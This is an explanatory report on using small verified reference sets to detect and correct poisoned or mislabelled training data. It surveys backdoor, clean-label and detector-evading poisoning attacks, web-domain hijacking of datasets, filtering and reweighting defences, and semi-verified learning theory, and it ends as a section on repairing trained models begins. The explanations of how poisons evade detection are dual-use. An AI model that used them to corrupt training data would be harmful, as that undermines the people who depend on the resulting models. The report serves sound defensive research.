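# Trusted reference datasets as a defence against poisoned training data: what must be true of the clean set

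## What is a trusted reference dataset, and what is assumed about it?

A trusted reference dataset is a small collection of examples that the people training a machine-learning model believe to be correct and use to judge a much larger collection of unknown quality. The idea comes up mostly in security, where somebody may have tampered with the large collection. That collection is far too big to read through, so the defender checks a few examples closely and uses them to judge the rest. Research papers call the small collection a trusted, verified, base, root or gold set; this report uses *reference set* for all of them.

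Builders train such a model on data they collect instead of writing its rules by hand. For a classifier, the data consists of inputs paired with labels, such as a photo and the word "fox". An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The model picks up any regularity that helps it match the labels, including ones the builders never noticed.

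A small company wants a program to name the animal in a photo, out of ten kinds. It scrapes 50,000 photos from the web and uses their captions as labels. Checking them all would cost too much, so an employee closely checks 200 and confirms that each picture and its label are in order. The 50,000 photos are the main dataset, whose size is *n*, and the 200 are the reference set, whose size is *m*. The contamination rate, *ρ* (rho), is the fraction of the main dataset that is bad, so 1,000 bad photos would make *ρ* = 0.02. The reference contamination, *q*, is the fraction of the reference set that is bad despite the checking, so two mistakes would make *q* = 0.01. The company can count *m* and *n*, but it has to guess *ρ* and usually assumes that *q* is zero.

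### Ordinary errors and deliberate ones

Some of the scraped captions will be wrong. For example, a badly laid out web page might place a photo of a dog above the word "fox". According to Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, large models tolerate a great deal of this random label noise, but even a minuscule amount of noise chosen by an adversary is enough to plant specific mistakes. Roughly speaking, random errors partly cancel out, while an attacker's examples all push the model in the same direction.

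Data poisoning means deliberately altering or inserting training examples to change what a model learns. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers attacked a system that generated signatures for computer worms. It also lists a few incidents outside the laboratory, including two against systems that kept learning from incoming data. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, and at about the same time spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour.

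Some poisoning makes the model worse at everything, which ordinary accuracy figures will usually reveal. Other attacks barely change overall accuracy. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to label one particular input, such as one photo of a fox, as "dog". A backdoor is broader. The model learns a response that appears only when an input contains the attacker's trigger. NIST describes the early BadNets attack of 2017, in which the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. In the animal example, the attacker might put a yellow square in the corner of a few hundred varied photos and label them all "dog". The trained model then labels ordinary photos correctly but answers "dog" whenever a photo contains a yellow square. The attack success rate is the share of photos with the trigger (or of targeted photos) for which the model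 gives the attacker's answer.

Clean-label poison consists of examples whose labels are correct and whose content looks normal to a person, so an employee is less likely to throw them out than a fox with a yellow square and the label "dog". The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) contrasts it with dirty-label poison, where the attacker also chooses the label for the altered input. In one clean-label technique, feature collision, the attacker changes the pixels of a real dog photo very slightly, until the model's internal representation of it nearly matches that of a fox photo the attacker wants misclassified. The label "dog" is still correct, but a model trained on the altered photo learns to classify the fox as a dog too. Clean-label backdoors put a faint trigger only on images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class. Clean-label attacks also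 suit cases where outsiders can submit data but someone else labels it, as NIST notes of malware files that antivirus tools label after submission.

### Where reference sets come from

The obvious way to get a clean set is to check data by hand. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, assume 250 guaranteed clean images because trusted human labour could make or filter that many. How reliably people can spot poisons depends on the attack. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, had 48 professional annotators inspect 16 sets of 1,000 images, with 10% of each set poisoned. The annotators missed about 8% of the poisons when the attacker had changed only labels, and about 11% when both label and image had changed. When only the image had changed, they missed over 86%, compared with about 90% for blind guessing.

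Suppose the company's 1,000 bad photos are all clean-label poison. A random draw of 200 would contain about four, and an employee no better than those annotators would miss three of them, perhaps all four. The study's images were only 32 pixels on a side, and Zeng and colleagues leave open whether people do better with sharper ones.

A defender may instead get the data from a supplier it trusts, or take the photos itself. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Sundara Pandian and Baheri, 2025) describes how to train a machine's controller to imitate recorded behaviour. It proposes taking the reference recordings from commissioning, when engineers install and test the machine, or from later supervised operation. These recordings are trusted because of the circumstances in which they were made, so nobody has to spot poisoned data by eye.

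If every source is suspect, the defender must pick a clean subset from the main dataset itself. Zeng and colleagues tested five automated methods, using each to select 1,000 images from a poisoned dataset. Several did worse than random selection against at least one attack. Under a backdoor attack called Narcissus, all 100 images that one of these methods selected from the attacked class were poisoned. Their own method, Meta-Sift, searches for a split of the dataset where a model trained on one part does badly on the other. They report that it selected subsets with no poisoned images under a wide range of attacks. It relies on the assumption that poisoning leaves a statistical trace, which attackers have a strong incentive to avoid leaving.

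Experiments on these defences tend to skip this difficulty. Researchers who have poisoned a dataset themselves know which examples are clean, unlike the company with its 200 photos. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, used that knowledge when they needed a reference set drawn from poisoned training data, and they say that the results are an upper bound.

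### Reference set and test set

A reference set is easy to confuse with a test set, the checked examples that most machine-learning projects already keep aside. Builders use a test set only to measure the finished model, by running it on examples it has never seen and counting the mistakes. They use a reference set to help shape the model, by deciding which of the 50,000 photos stay in, how much each one counts, or how to repair the model afterwards. Even Sundara Pandian and Baheri, who never train their controller on the reference recordings, use them to set the weights on everything else. A bad example in the reference set can therefore change the model itself, while one in the test set only makes its score slightly wrong.

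The same 200 photos therefore should not be used both to build the model and to test it. A model built to agree with them will score well on them, so the score will be weak evidence of how it performs on other photos.

A clean test set also doesn't reveal a backdoor, because none of its photos carries the trigger. Alex and colleagues measure attack success by inserting the trigger into every test image outside the attacker's chosen class, which they can do because they planted it. A real defender doesn't know the trigger and can measure little beyond ordinary accuracy.

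### Five assumptions

Sundara Pandian and Baheri write the defender's situation as a mixture. In the notation above,

p(x) = (1 − ρ) · p_clean(x) + ρ · p_bad(x)

where p(x) is the probability of drawing example x from the main dataset. With probability 1 − *ρ* the draw comes from the clean distribution, and with probability *ρ* from a bad one, which may be anything at all. The reference set is then *m* draws from p_clean alone, with *m* much smaller than *n*. That is a compact way of putting a good deal of trust in 200 photos. Spelled out, it takes five assumptions to make the defence work: purity, size, representativeness, distinguishability and integrity.

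*Purity* means that the reference set contains no bad examples, so *q* = 0. If a photo with a yellow square has slipped in, the defence treats yellow squares as normal and accepts the other photos that have them. Zeng and colleagues found that a single poisoned image among 100 was enough to disable one detector. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the requirement by including a few confirmed poisons, marked as poisons, so that the defence can compare against both kinds, but every example must still be correctly marked as clean or poisoned.

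The set must also have sufficient *size*. Two hundred photos of ten animals make 20 per animal, and if none of the 20 dogs happens to stand in snow, a snowy dog may look like an intruder. When the set is too small the defence mistakes accidents of the sample for rules, and it both discards good photos and misses bad ones. Published methods differ enormously in what they ask for. Han and colleagues list some that use 100 examples and one, De-Pois, that by default uses 20% of the training data, or 10,000 images on a common benchmark; its accuracy falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as the share shrinks toward 0.5%. The company's 200 photos are 0.4% of its main dataset. (With enough clean data, of course, one could train on that alone and forget the rest.)

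*Representativeness* means that the reference set resembles the good part of the main dataset. If an employee checks only bright daytime photos, every example in the set will be fine, but there will be no night scenes. The defence will then tend to treat good night photos as suspect, and the finished model will perform poorly on night scenes. In a small experiment, Han and colleagues compared two equally clean reference sets, one spread evenly over ten classes and one drawn at random. Their method threw out about 180 to 220 good images with the even set and about 1,500 to 2,200 with the random one. Size matters too, because a random draw of 20 images (their usual number) will on average miss about one of the ten classes.

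Even a perfect reference set is useless unless bad data differs from good data in some way that the method can measure. This condition, *distinguishability*, depends more on the attack and the method than on the reference set. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes poisons built to get past common anomaly detectors. Adding 3% of such points raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24%. One technique placed the poisons close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal. The detectors had learned what "normal" meant from the contaminated data, so a clean reference set would presumably expose an isolated cluster. It would help less against the paper's other technique, which searches for the most damaging points that still lie within the detector's limits.

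A more basic obstacle is that, according to a result cited by NIST, backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data unless one makes further assumptions about the attack. To a learning algorithm, "yellow square means dog" is the same sort of fact as "stripes mean zebra". Every defence therefore relies on some extra assumption about how poison behaves. Alex and colleagues, for instance, assume that a model learns poisoned images unusually fast or unusually slowly, and they use their 250 clean images to establish the usual pace.

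The last assumption, *integrity*, is that nobody has altered the reference set since somebody checked it. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses, and whoever controls an address can swap the picture. Carlini and colleagues showed that in 2023 an attacker could have spent $60 on expired domains and controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. If the employee saved only the addresses of the 200 photos, the company may later download 200 different photos and trust them because somebody checked the old ones. Comparing cryptographic hashes would reveal the change.

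Each of the five assumptions can fail on its own. The daytime photos are pure but unrepresentative. If a clean-label poison fooled the employee on Monday and nobody has changed the set by Friday, the set is unaltered but still impure. Even a large, varied and pure set does not help against poison that the method cannot detect.

These assumptions can also conflict. Suppose that each photo that passes inspection still has a one in 200 chance of being bad, independently of the others. Then a reference set of 200 is entirely clean about 37% of the time, and a set of 1,000 less than 1% of the time, so a larger set is less likely to be entirely clean. Drawing the set from the main dataset makes it resemble that dataset, but may also bring in the attacker's examples. Commissioning records date from before most attackers could reach the machine, but machines drift as they age (NIST mentions that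 operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors for this reason). After a few years, the cleanest records may no longer match how the plant behaves.

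## Why can a few verified examples help when most of the data may be bad?

Suppose an attacker supplies half of the company's 50,000 photos, and this half consists of ordinary animal photos with the labels "fox" and "dog" swapped. The two halves are equally large and equally consistent, so an algorithm that sees only the photos and their labels cannot determine which half is correctly labelled. More data of the same kind or a better algorithm would not help, but one photo of a fox with a verified label would show which half is correct.

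Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, describe the same obstacle to estimating a mean. When *ρ* = 1/2, the bad data can have the same distribution as the good data, shifted by a large amount. The dataset then contains two identical clouds of points, and either centre could be the true mean. A larger *ρ* allows more fake clouds. At *ρ* = 0.9, nine fake clouds and the real one can each hold a tenth of the data. When *ρ* is below one half, the attacker has too few points to copy all the good data. For data of limited spread, Charikar and colleagues prove that a single estimate of the mean is enough once 51% of the points are good.

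The attacks described earlier mostly affect only a few per cent of the data. The case where most of the data may be bad is still worth studying because it isolates what the verified examples contribute. Without them, no algorithm can narrow the possible answers to one.

### A short list instead of one answer

If ten clouds of data points look equally real, an algorithm can still report all ten centres. This is called *list-decodable learning*. The algorithm must return at most L answers and guarantee that at least one is within an error ε of the truth, but it need not identify which one. Charikar and colleagues take the idea from 2008 work by Balcan and others. The name comes from coding theory, where a decoder that receives a badly garbled message may return a few possible originals.

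The list can be short even though 90% of the data may be anything at all. Bad points that closely resemble the good ones shift the answer only a little. Those that shift it a lot look different from the good ones, so the algorithm can separate them into their own cluster.

Charikar and colleagues turn this intuition into a counting argument. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 points are good. A set of at least 10,000 points is *stable* if the mean of any 500 or more of its points is close to the mean of the whole set. Good data from a well-behaved distribution is stable, at least after removing a few outliers. Suppose we search for stable sets and keep a new one only if it shares at most 500 points with each set already kept. We can keep at most 20 such sets from 100,000 points. When no more can be added, the good set must share at least 500 points with one of the kept sets, because otherwise the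 search would have added it. The mean of the shared points is close to the mean of both sets, so the two sets have similar means. The search therefore produces at most 20 candidate means, at least one of which is close to the mean of the good data.

Trying every possible set would take far too long, so Charikar and colleagues propose an algorithm that gives each data point its own estimate, limits how spread out the estimates can be, and reduces the weight of points that are hard to fit within that limit. For a mean in *d* dimensions, it returns roughly 1/(1 − *ρ*) candidates and needs *n* to be at least about *d*/(1 − *ρ*).

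### Choosing from the list

The same paper defines the *semi-verified model*, which adds a reference set. The learner receives *n* untrusted points, of which (1 − *ρ*)*n* come from the target distribution and the rest are arbitrary. It also receives *m* points verified to come from that distribution. The question is whether a large untrusted dataset can reduce the amount of trusted data the learner needs.

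Anyone who can produce a short list of candidates can solve the semi-verified problem by using the verified points to choose among them. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple way to choose. For each pair of well-separated candidates, the method projects the verified points onto the line through both and picks the candidate closer to the average of the projected points. With high probability, a candidate that wins all its comparisons is close to the true mean.

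The chance that one comparison goes wrong falls exponentially as the number of verified points, *m*, grows, so *m* need only grow with the logarithm of the list's length, L. A list of 1,000 requires about three times as many verified points as a list of ten.

The reduction also works in the other direction. Suppose a method needs *m* verified points and there are none. One can draw *m* points at random from the untrusted data, run the method as if they were verified, and record its answer. All *m* points will be good with probability (1 − *ρ*)^*m*, so about (1/(1 − *ρ*))^*m* attempts should include, on average, one that uses only good points. With *ρ* = 0.9 and *m* = 3, that means a list of 1,000 candidate answers. A thousand random triples contain at least one all-good triple about 63% of the time, and a few thousand make it nearly certain. With *m* = 100, the list would have 10^100 entries,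 which is too many to be useful.

This second reduction is mainly useful for proving limits. If a method needed very few verified points, guessing those points would give a fairly short list. So if we can prove that no short list exists, any method needs more verified points.

### A worked example

Estimating a mean shows how much the untrusted data can add. Suppose each example is a list of *d* = 10,000 numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a grey photo of 100 by 100 pixels. The good examples have a standard deviation of at most σ in any direction, and the error is the straight-line distance between the estimate and their true mean. When the standard deviation is about σ in every direction, a single good example typically lies about σ√*d* = 100σ from the mean. The figures below leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how the error grows but don't predict its exact size.

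The defender could ignore the untrusted data and average the *m* verified examples. Each of the *d* = 10,000 coordinates of that average would be off by about σ/√*m*. These errors combine to put the average about σ√(*d*/*m*) from the true mean, which is 10σ when *m* = 100.

Alternatively, the defender could extract a list of candidates from the untrusted data and use the verified examples only to choose among them. Charikar and colleagues showed that the best candidate has an error of about σ/√(1 − *ρ*), which is about 3.2σ at *ρ* = 0.9. Using a dataset that is nine-tenths bad therefore cuts the error to a third.

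The 100 verified examples are too few to locate the mean in 10,000 dimensions, but they are plenty for choosing between two candidates. That choice depends only on position along the line joining them, where the average of the verified examples is off by about σ/√*m*, or 0.1σ. The untrusted data narrows the search from thousands of dimensions to about ten candidates, and the verified data is used to choose one.

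But the error of 3.2σ does not shrink as *n* grows, because the attacker can always add bad points close enough to the good ones to blend in. It also shrinks little as *m* grows, once there are enough verified examples to make the choice. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade observe in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) that typical error bounds for the semi-verified model depend on the fraction of good data, not on the number of clean samples. Averaging the verified data keeps getting more accurate as *m* grows, and it becomes the better method once σ√(*d*/*m*) falls below σ/√(1 − *ρ*). This happens when *m* exceeds about (1 − *ρ*)*d*, which is 1,000 verified examples in this case.

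Restoring the logarithm raises the 3.2σ to about 5.5σ and lowers the crossover to between 300 and 400. The constants could move the crossover again, but the dependence on *d* should remain. With only a handful of dimensions, a few verified examples already do better alone, and the untrusted data adds nothing to this kind of estimate.

### When most of the raters are unreliable

Crowdsourcing offers a different kind of redundancy, because many people can judge the same item. In *A Data Prism*, Meister and Valiant (2017) consider yes-or-no questions about a collection of items, such as "Is this a fox?". Each rater answers for *r* randomly chosen items. A good rater gets each answer wrong independently with probability *p*, while bad raters may answer however they like and may coordinate. The learner also knows the true answers for a few random items.

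The learner can provably recover nearly all the answers as long as the fraction of good raters exceeds 1/(2 − 2*p*)^*r*, where *p* is the error rate of good raters and *r* is the number of items each person rates. If good raters make no mistakes and everyone rates ten items, the threshold is one good rater in 1,024. If good raters err 10% of the time, it rises to about one in 357.

Ten yes-or-no items have 1,024 possible patterns of answers. If good raters make up more than 1/1,024 of the crowd, the correct pattern must turn up more than 1/1,024 of the time, whatever the other raters do. Since the frequencies of all the patterns add up to one, some other pattern must turn up less than 1/1,024 of the time, and the learner can rule it out. Doing this for every group of ten items leaves only a limited number of substantially different answer sheets for the whole collection, and the learner uses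 the verified answers to choose among them. If good raters make up exactly 1/1,024 of the crowd, the bad raters can make all 1,024 patterns equally common, and the ratings then contain no information.

The number of raters must grow roughly as the number of items to the power *r*, where *r* is the number of ratings per person, so 1,000 photos with ten ratings per person would take around 10^30 people. The number of verified answers doesn't depend on how many items there are, but it can still be large. For ten ratings per person and 1% errors, the formula for the fast algorithm gives something like 100 million. A slower method would need a few thousand, which is more than the number of photos, so checking all 1,000 by hand would be simpler. The result is best read as showing how little good data is needed in principle.

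Meister and Valiant's motivating example is a company that has a large market survey, with no record of who answered, and wants to know what students think. It asks a few students about a few products and uses their replies to pick out the students' preferences from the survey. The example has no attacker, and everyone else's answers count as "bad data" even if they are honest. In this theory, "good" means "from the same population as the verified points".

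Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, study how to train a classifier on labels from such a crowd. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning requires the learner to bring the classifier's error below any chosen level with high probability. Majorities can be wrong even when nobody is malicious. The paper cites an experiment in which over 60% of respondents endorsed the claim that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Zeng and Shen note that if most workers are adversarial and each item gets only one label, the best error that can be guaranteed is about *ρ*, which is worse than tossing a coin.

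Their remedy combines many workers per item with a trusted expert who answers a limited number of questions. Suppose that 80% of the workers are adversarial and the others err at most 1% of the time. At most about 80.2% of the workers can then agree on a wrong answer, counting all the adversaries and the few honest workers who err. If more than that agree on a label, it must be right. Otherwise, the algorithm asks the expert and discards the workers who were wrong. Adversaries therefore have to answer correctly or risk being discarded.

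With this method, the number of questions to the expert doesn't grow with the size of the training set, and the number of labels is only a constant multiple of what a perfect crowd would require. However, the honest workers' error rate must be below (1 − *ρ*)/16, which is 1.25% when 80% of the crowd is adversarial (*ρ* = 0.8). The proof also assumes that only the labels can be bad, because whoever runs the project usually controls the items. It therefore covers a dishonest worker who labels a fox "dog", but not an attacker who alters the photo. A company with only one scraped caption per photo can't use the method either, because it has no crowd of workers to compare.

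### Longer lists and finer answers

The 3.2σ in the worked example applies to any distribution of limited spread. If the good data follows a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in every direction, the error can be smaller. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier algorithms had already reached an error of about σ√ln(1/(1 − *ρ*)), or 1.5σ at *ρ* = 0.9, with a list of about 1/(1 − *ρ*) candidates. No list of similar length can do much better. The older proofs also gave no way to distinguish the full bell curve from a slice of it, and the rightmost tenth of a bell curve has a mean about 1.75 standard deviations off centre.

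Chen and colleagues found that a longer list can reduce the error further. A list of about exp(ln²(1/(1 − *ρ*))/ε²) candidates is enough to get within ε of the mean (measured in units of σ), and no substantially shorter list is enough. The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions.

In the proof, a candidate is plausible only if the dataset contains a full bell-shaped cloud around it that makes up a fraction 1 − *ρ* of all the points. If the candidates are far apart, at least half of each cloud lies nearer to its own centre than to any other. These halves don't overlap and must all fit into one dataset, so at *ρ* = 0.9 there can be at most 20 candidates. When candidates are close together, their clouds overlap and more of them fit. Most of the proof is about limiting how many more.

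The number of verified points needed to choose from the list grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so even a huge list requires few of them. With ε = 0.5, *ρ* = 0.9 and the unknown constants set to one, the list has about 1.6 billion entries, but about 85 verified points are enough to choose from it. Averaging verified data alone would take 40,000 points to reach the same error in 10,000 dimensions.

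Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs at least exp(L) untrusted points, where L is the length of the list. In this example, that number has about 700 million digits, which makes the algorithm impractical for photos. They describe the requirement as polynomial, which is correct if *ρ* and ε are fixed and only the dimension grows.

Chen and colleagues make stronger assumptions about the good data than Charikar and colleagues, which is why their result seems to clash with a limit the earlier paper had proved. In the worked example, that limit implies that no method can reliably get the error below about 0.3σ with fewer than roughly 3,000 verified points, however much untrusted data it has. By Chen and colleagues' formula, again with the constants set to one, fewer than 700 would be enough. Charikar and colleagues assume only an upper limit on the good data's spread. Their attacker can arrange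 the data so that it all looks like one plain bell curve, inside which the good tenth forms a slightly narrower bell curve centred somewhere else. Chen and colleagues assume that the spread is known exactly and is the same in every direction, so the attacker cannot hide the good data this way. Much of the improvement therefore depends on knowing in advance what good data looks like.

It is still unclear how best to combine verified and unverified data. Chen and colleagues mention that Chaudhuri and colleagues had asked a few months earlier what the optimal error rate for semi-verified learning is. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider examples that each have their own known probability of being bad. A reference set alongside a contaminated dataset is the special case in which the *m* reference examples have probability zero and the rest have probability *ρ*.

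If we know only that the good data lies within a ball of a given radius, they show that the best method discards every example above some level of corruption. With 100 verified examples and *ρ* = 0.9, it would average the 100 and ignore the rest. This fits the worked example, because in the worst case such data varies only along a single line, and in one dimension the verified examples alone give a better estimate anyway. For Gaussian data with a reasonable number of clean examples, their upper and lower limits on the squared error differ by a factor of √*d*, which is 100 when *d* = 10,000. Whether the untrusted examples are worth keeping could depend on where the lowest achievable error falls between those limits.

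### What the proofs take for granted

All the semi-verified results need the verified points to come from exactly the target distribution. The comparison of two candidates shows why. It checks on which side of a midpoint the verified average falls, and if the verified points lean to one side for some reason of their own, more of them will only make the wrong choice more certain. (How much of a mismatch a method can stand is the subject of a later section.)

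The verified examples help only if a known fraction of the main dataset also comes from the same distribution. As Charikar and colleagues acknowledge, the untrusted data is no help without some assumption about it. The algorithm uses this fraction to determine how small a cluster it must consider. A low guess does little harm. If the company assumes that 10% of its data is good and the truth is 30%, it gets a longer list of candidate answers than necessary. But if the truth is 1%, the real cluster may be too small to make the list, and the company will then use the verified points to choose the best of several wrong answers.

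The main theorems of Charikar and colleagues also require the measure of error to be convex, which roughly means that it has a single valley, so training can't get stuck in a higher one. This is true for averages and simple linear models, but not for the neural networks that classify photos. Even when the error is convex, the theorems sometimes guarantee nothing useful. For one standard linear classification problem, Charikar and colleagues point out that their bound is no better than what a model that ignores its input would achieve.

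A limit on the overall error rate may also not stop an attacker who cares about very few inputs. Meister and Valiant guarantee that at most a fraction ε of the answers will be wrong, and they give an example in which nobody could remove the last few errors without verifying a substantial share of all the items. An attacker who wants a particular photo of a fox to pass as a dog succeeds if that photo is among the errors the guarantee allows.

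## How is a reference set used to filter data, correct labels or repair a model?

The theorems in the previous section don't cover the neural networks that classify photos, so defenders of these networks mostly use methods without guarantees. The company with 200 checked photos can look for the bad photos among its 50,000 and remove them, estimate how the captions went wrong and allow for those errors, give some photos more weight than others during training, or train on everything and then repair the finished model.

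All of these methods depend equally on the integrity of the reference set, because none of them would reveal that somebody had altered it. They differ in how much they depend on purity, size, representativeness and distinguishability.

### Filtering out bad examples

One of the oldest filters is Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which Nelson and others proposed in 2008. As Koh and colleagues describe it, the defender trains one model on the reference set alone and another on the reference set plus one candidate example. If the two models differ significantly (for the worse, as the name implies), the defender rejects the candidate. To test every candidate, the company would have to train 50,000 extra models on 201 photos each. That is manageable for a simple spam filter but takes a lot of compute for a neural network.

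RONI tests candidates one at a time, so it works better against stray errors than against coordinated attacks. A single photo of a fox with a yellow square and the label "dog" hardly affects how a model classifies photos without yellow squares, so it would probably pass. The next few hundred like it would probably pass too, and together they plant the backdoor. A correctly labelled photo of a dog in snow might well fail, because it is unlike anything in the 200 and could change the model more.

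Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *De-Pois*, avoid the repeated training by building one model from trusted data and checking every candidate against it. Their tool is the generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other: a generator invents examples, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. De-Pois uses it in three steps:

1. A generator learns from the trusted examples to produce many synthetic ones of each class. A further network, the authenticator, classifies each synthetic example, and the generator is penalised when a supposed dog doesn't come out as a dog.
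2. A second generative adversarial network trains on the enlarged set. The defender keeps its discriminator as the "mimic model", a stand-in for the model that clean data alone would have produced.
3. The mimic model scores every example in the main dataset, and the defender discards those that score below a set boundary.

Chen and colleagues report that accuracy and the F1 score (which combines the share of poison found with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) each averaged above 0.9 across four kinds of attack. These were targeted clean-label poisons, flipped labels, poisons made by a generative network, and attacks on models that predict numbers. They call their method, De-Pois, attack-agnostic, but none of the four attacks plants a backdoor with a trigger, and the method assumes that poisoned and clean examples differ in their features. The enlarged set also can't contain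 much that the trusted examples lacked. A generator can turn 20 dog photos into 2,000, but if none of the 20 shows snow, it can't learn from them what snow looks like. This may be part of why the accuracy of De-Pois drops to about 0.7 when the trusted share is as small as the company's.

Filters depend most on distinguishability, and in a demanding form. Each bad example has to look bad, or do measurable harm, on its own.

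### Estimating how the labels went wrong

If only the labels are wrong, the company can keep all its photos. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) use the trusted examples to estimate how often each true label is replaced by each wrong one. Their method, Gold Loss Correction, starts by training an ordinary classifier on the untrusted data, so that it learns to predict the label a photo would get, right or wrong. The company then runs this classifier on the trusted photos and averages the predicted probabilities for each true class.

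Suppose there are only foxes and dogs. On the trusted fox photos, the classifier gives "fox" an average probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3. On the trusted dogs, it gives "fox" 0.1 and "dog" 0.9. These averages form a table, the corruption matrix:

| True class | Caption "fox" | Caption "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The defender then trains a second classifier to predict the true class, and uses the table to convert its predictions into caption probabilities before comparing them with the captions. If it gives a photo a 95% chance of being a fox, the table converts this into a 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 67% chance that the caption is "fox", and a 33% chance that it is "dog". If the caption is "dog", the usual penalty (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the observed label) is −ln 0.33, or about 1.1. Without the correction it would be −ln 0.05, or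 about 3.0, and training would push the classifier much harder towards the wrong answer.

The same arithmetic shows that the method breaks down when foxes and dogs are captioned "fox" at similar rates. Let *a* be the share of foxes captioned "fox", *b* the share of dogs captioned "fox", and *s* the probability that a given photo has the caption "fox". The probability that the photo shows a fox is then (*s* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). With *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.1, an error of 0.05 in *s* becomes an error of about 0.08 in the result. With *a* = 0.55 and *b* = 0.45, it becomes 0.5. If *a* and *b* are equal, the captions carry no information about which animal is shown. The method still works when captions are usually wrong, as long as they are wrong in a regular way. If every fox has the caption "dog" and every dog "fox", the table swaps them back, as one verified photo did in the previous section.

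Hendrycks and colleagues tested this correction on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photos in ten classes, with 5% of them trusted. For each class, they changed a share of the labels to one other class, raising that share in steps from zero to 100%. Averaged over all the steps, the test error was about 7% with the correction, 40% when they trained only on the trusted photos, and 53% when they trained on everything without the correction. The untrusted data helps less once clean data is plentiful. In a test on labelling parts of speech in tweets, with a quarter of the data trusted and labels scrambled evenly, the correction reduced the average error from 16.3% to 15.5%.

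The method assumes that errors depend on the class and not on the individual photo. A backdoor violates this assumption because its labels are wrong only where there is a yellow square. No trusted photo has one, so the first classifier gets the trusted photos right and the table shows hardly any corruption. Clean-label poison already has correct labels, so the method has none to correct. Even for honest mistakes, the trusted photos have to be representative. If captions go wrong mostly on blurry night photos and the employee checked only daytime ones, the table will underestimate how often the captions are wrong.

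### Letting the reference set decide what counts

A model may get a training photo badly wrong because the label is false, or because the photo is a correctly labelled example of something rare. A mislabelled photo should count for less in training, while a rare one should perhaps count for more, and simpler weighting rules can't tell which is which. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) argue that a small set of clean, unbiased examples is necessary to distinguish them.

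Their method uses gradients. A network learns in small steps, and the gradient of an example says how to change the network's internal numbers in order to change the error on that example fastest. If a training photo and the reference photos call for similar changes, a step that helps with the one should help with the others. At each step of training, the method therefore does the following:

1. It draws a small batch from the main dataset and another from the reference set.
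2. It calculates how a slight increase in each training example's weight would affect the error on the reference batch after one step.
3. It gives a weight of zero to every example that would raise this error, weights the others in proportion to how much they would lower it, and scales the weights to add up to one.
4. It takes the real training step with these weights.

The second step amounts to taking the dot product of each example's gradient and the average gradient of the reference batch. For example, if a network has only two parameters, the reference gradient is (1, 1), and three photos have gradients (2, 1), (1, 0) and (−2, 1), the products are 3, 1 and −1. Setting the negative product to zero and dividing the others by their sum gives the photos weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Ren and colleagues estimate that training takes about three times as long as usual. They also prove that the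 error on the reference set never rises if the steps are small enough and the error varies smoothly.

Shu and others (2019) developed this into MW-Net, or Meta-Weight-Net. According to *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025), MW-Net learns a smooth function that turns a statistic, such as an example's current error, into a weight, adjusting the function to reduce error on the clean set. The function can therefore favour hard examples in one dataset and easy ones in another. But if current error is its only input, two examples with the same error get the same weight. Koh and colleagues built poisons that the corrupted model fits well, so a low error doesn't indicate that an example is clean.

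Zhang and colleagues also show that learned weights of this kind can stop working partway through training. Their theorem covers very wide networks and two classes, and assumes that the network represents examples of the same class similarly and examples of different classes differently. At first, the weights of correctly labelled examples rise to one and those of mislabelled examples fall to zero. They stay there until the network fits the reference set closely, after which the mislabelled examples may regain some weight.

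The reason is that the change in a training example's weight is a sum over all the reference examples. Each term is the network's error on the training example times its error on the reference example times the similarity of the two. Once the errors on the reference set are close to zero, so is the sum, and small approximation errors then determine which way the weights move. In an experiment with two classes of handwritten digits, the weights of mislabelled examples drifted slowly away from zero late in training. A large network can fit 200 photos quickly, so it may be better for the company to freeze the weights early.

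Zhang and colleagues use a substitute that takes less computation. They score each training example by how similar the network's internal representation of it is to its representations of reference examples with the same label and with different labels. They report higher accuracy than earlier weighting and selection methods on several benchmarks of label noise. None of this work addresses attacks that leave the labels unchanged. A dog photo with a faint trigger and the label "dog" has mostly the same effect on training as the clean dog photos, so its gradient is similar to theirs and its weight increases.

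Learned weights make purity especially important, because the error on the reference set is the very quantity the method tries to reduce. A fox labelled "dog" in the reference set raises the weight of every similar mistake in the main dataset. (How much impurity such methods can stand, and how to get weights from density ratios instead of gradients, are matters for later sections.)

### Repairing a trained model

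Sometimes the company can't access the poisoned data, for instance because it downloaded a finished model. It can then use the reference set to look for a backdoor in the model itself.

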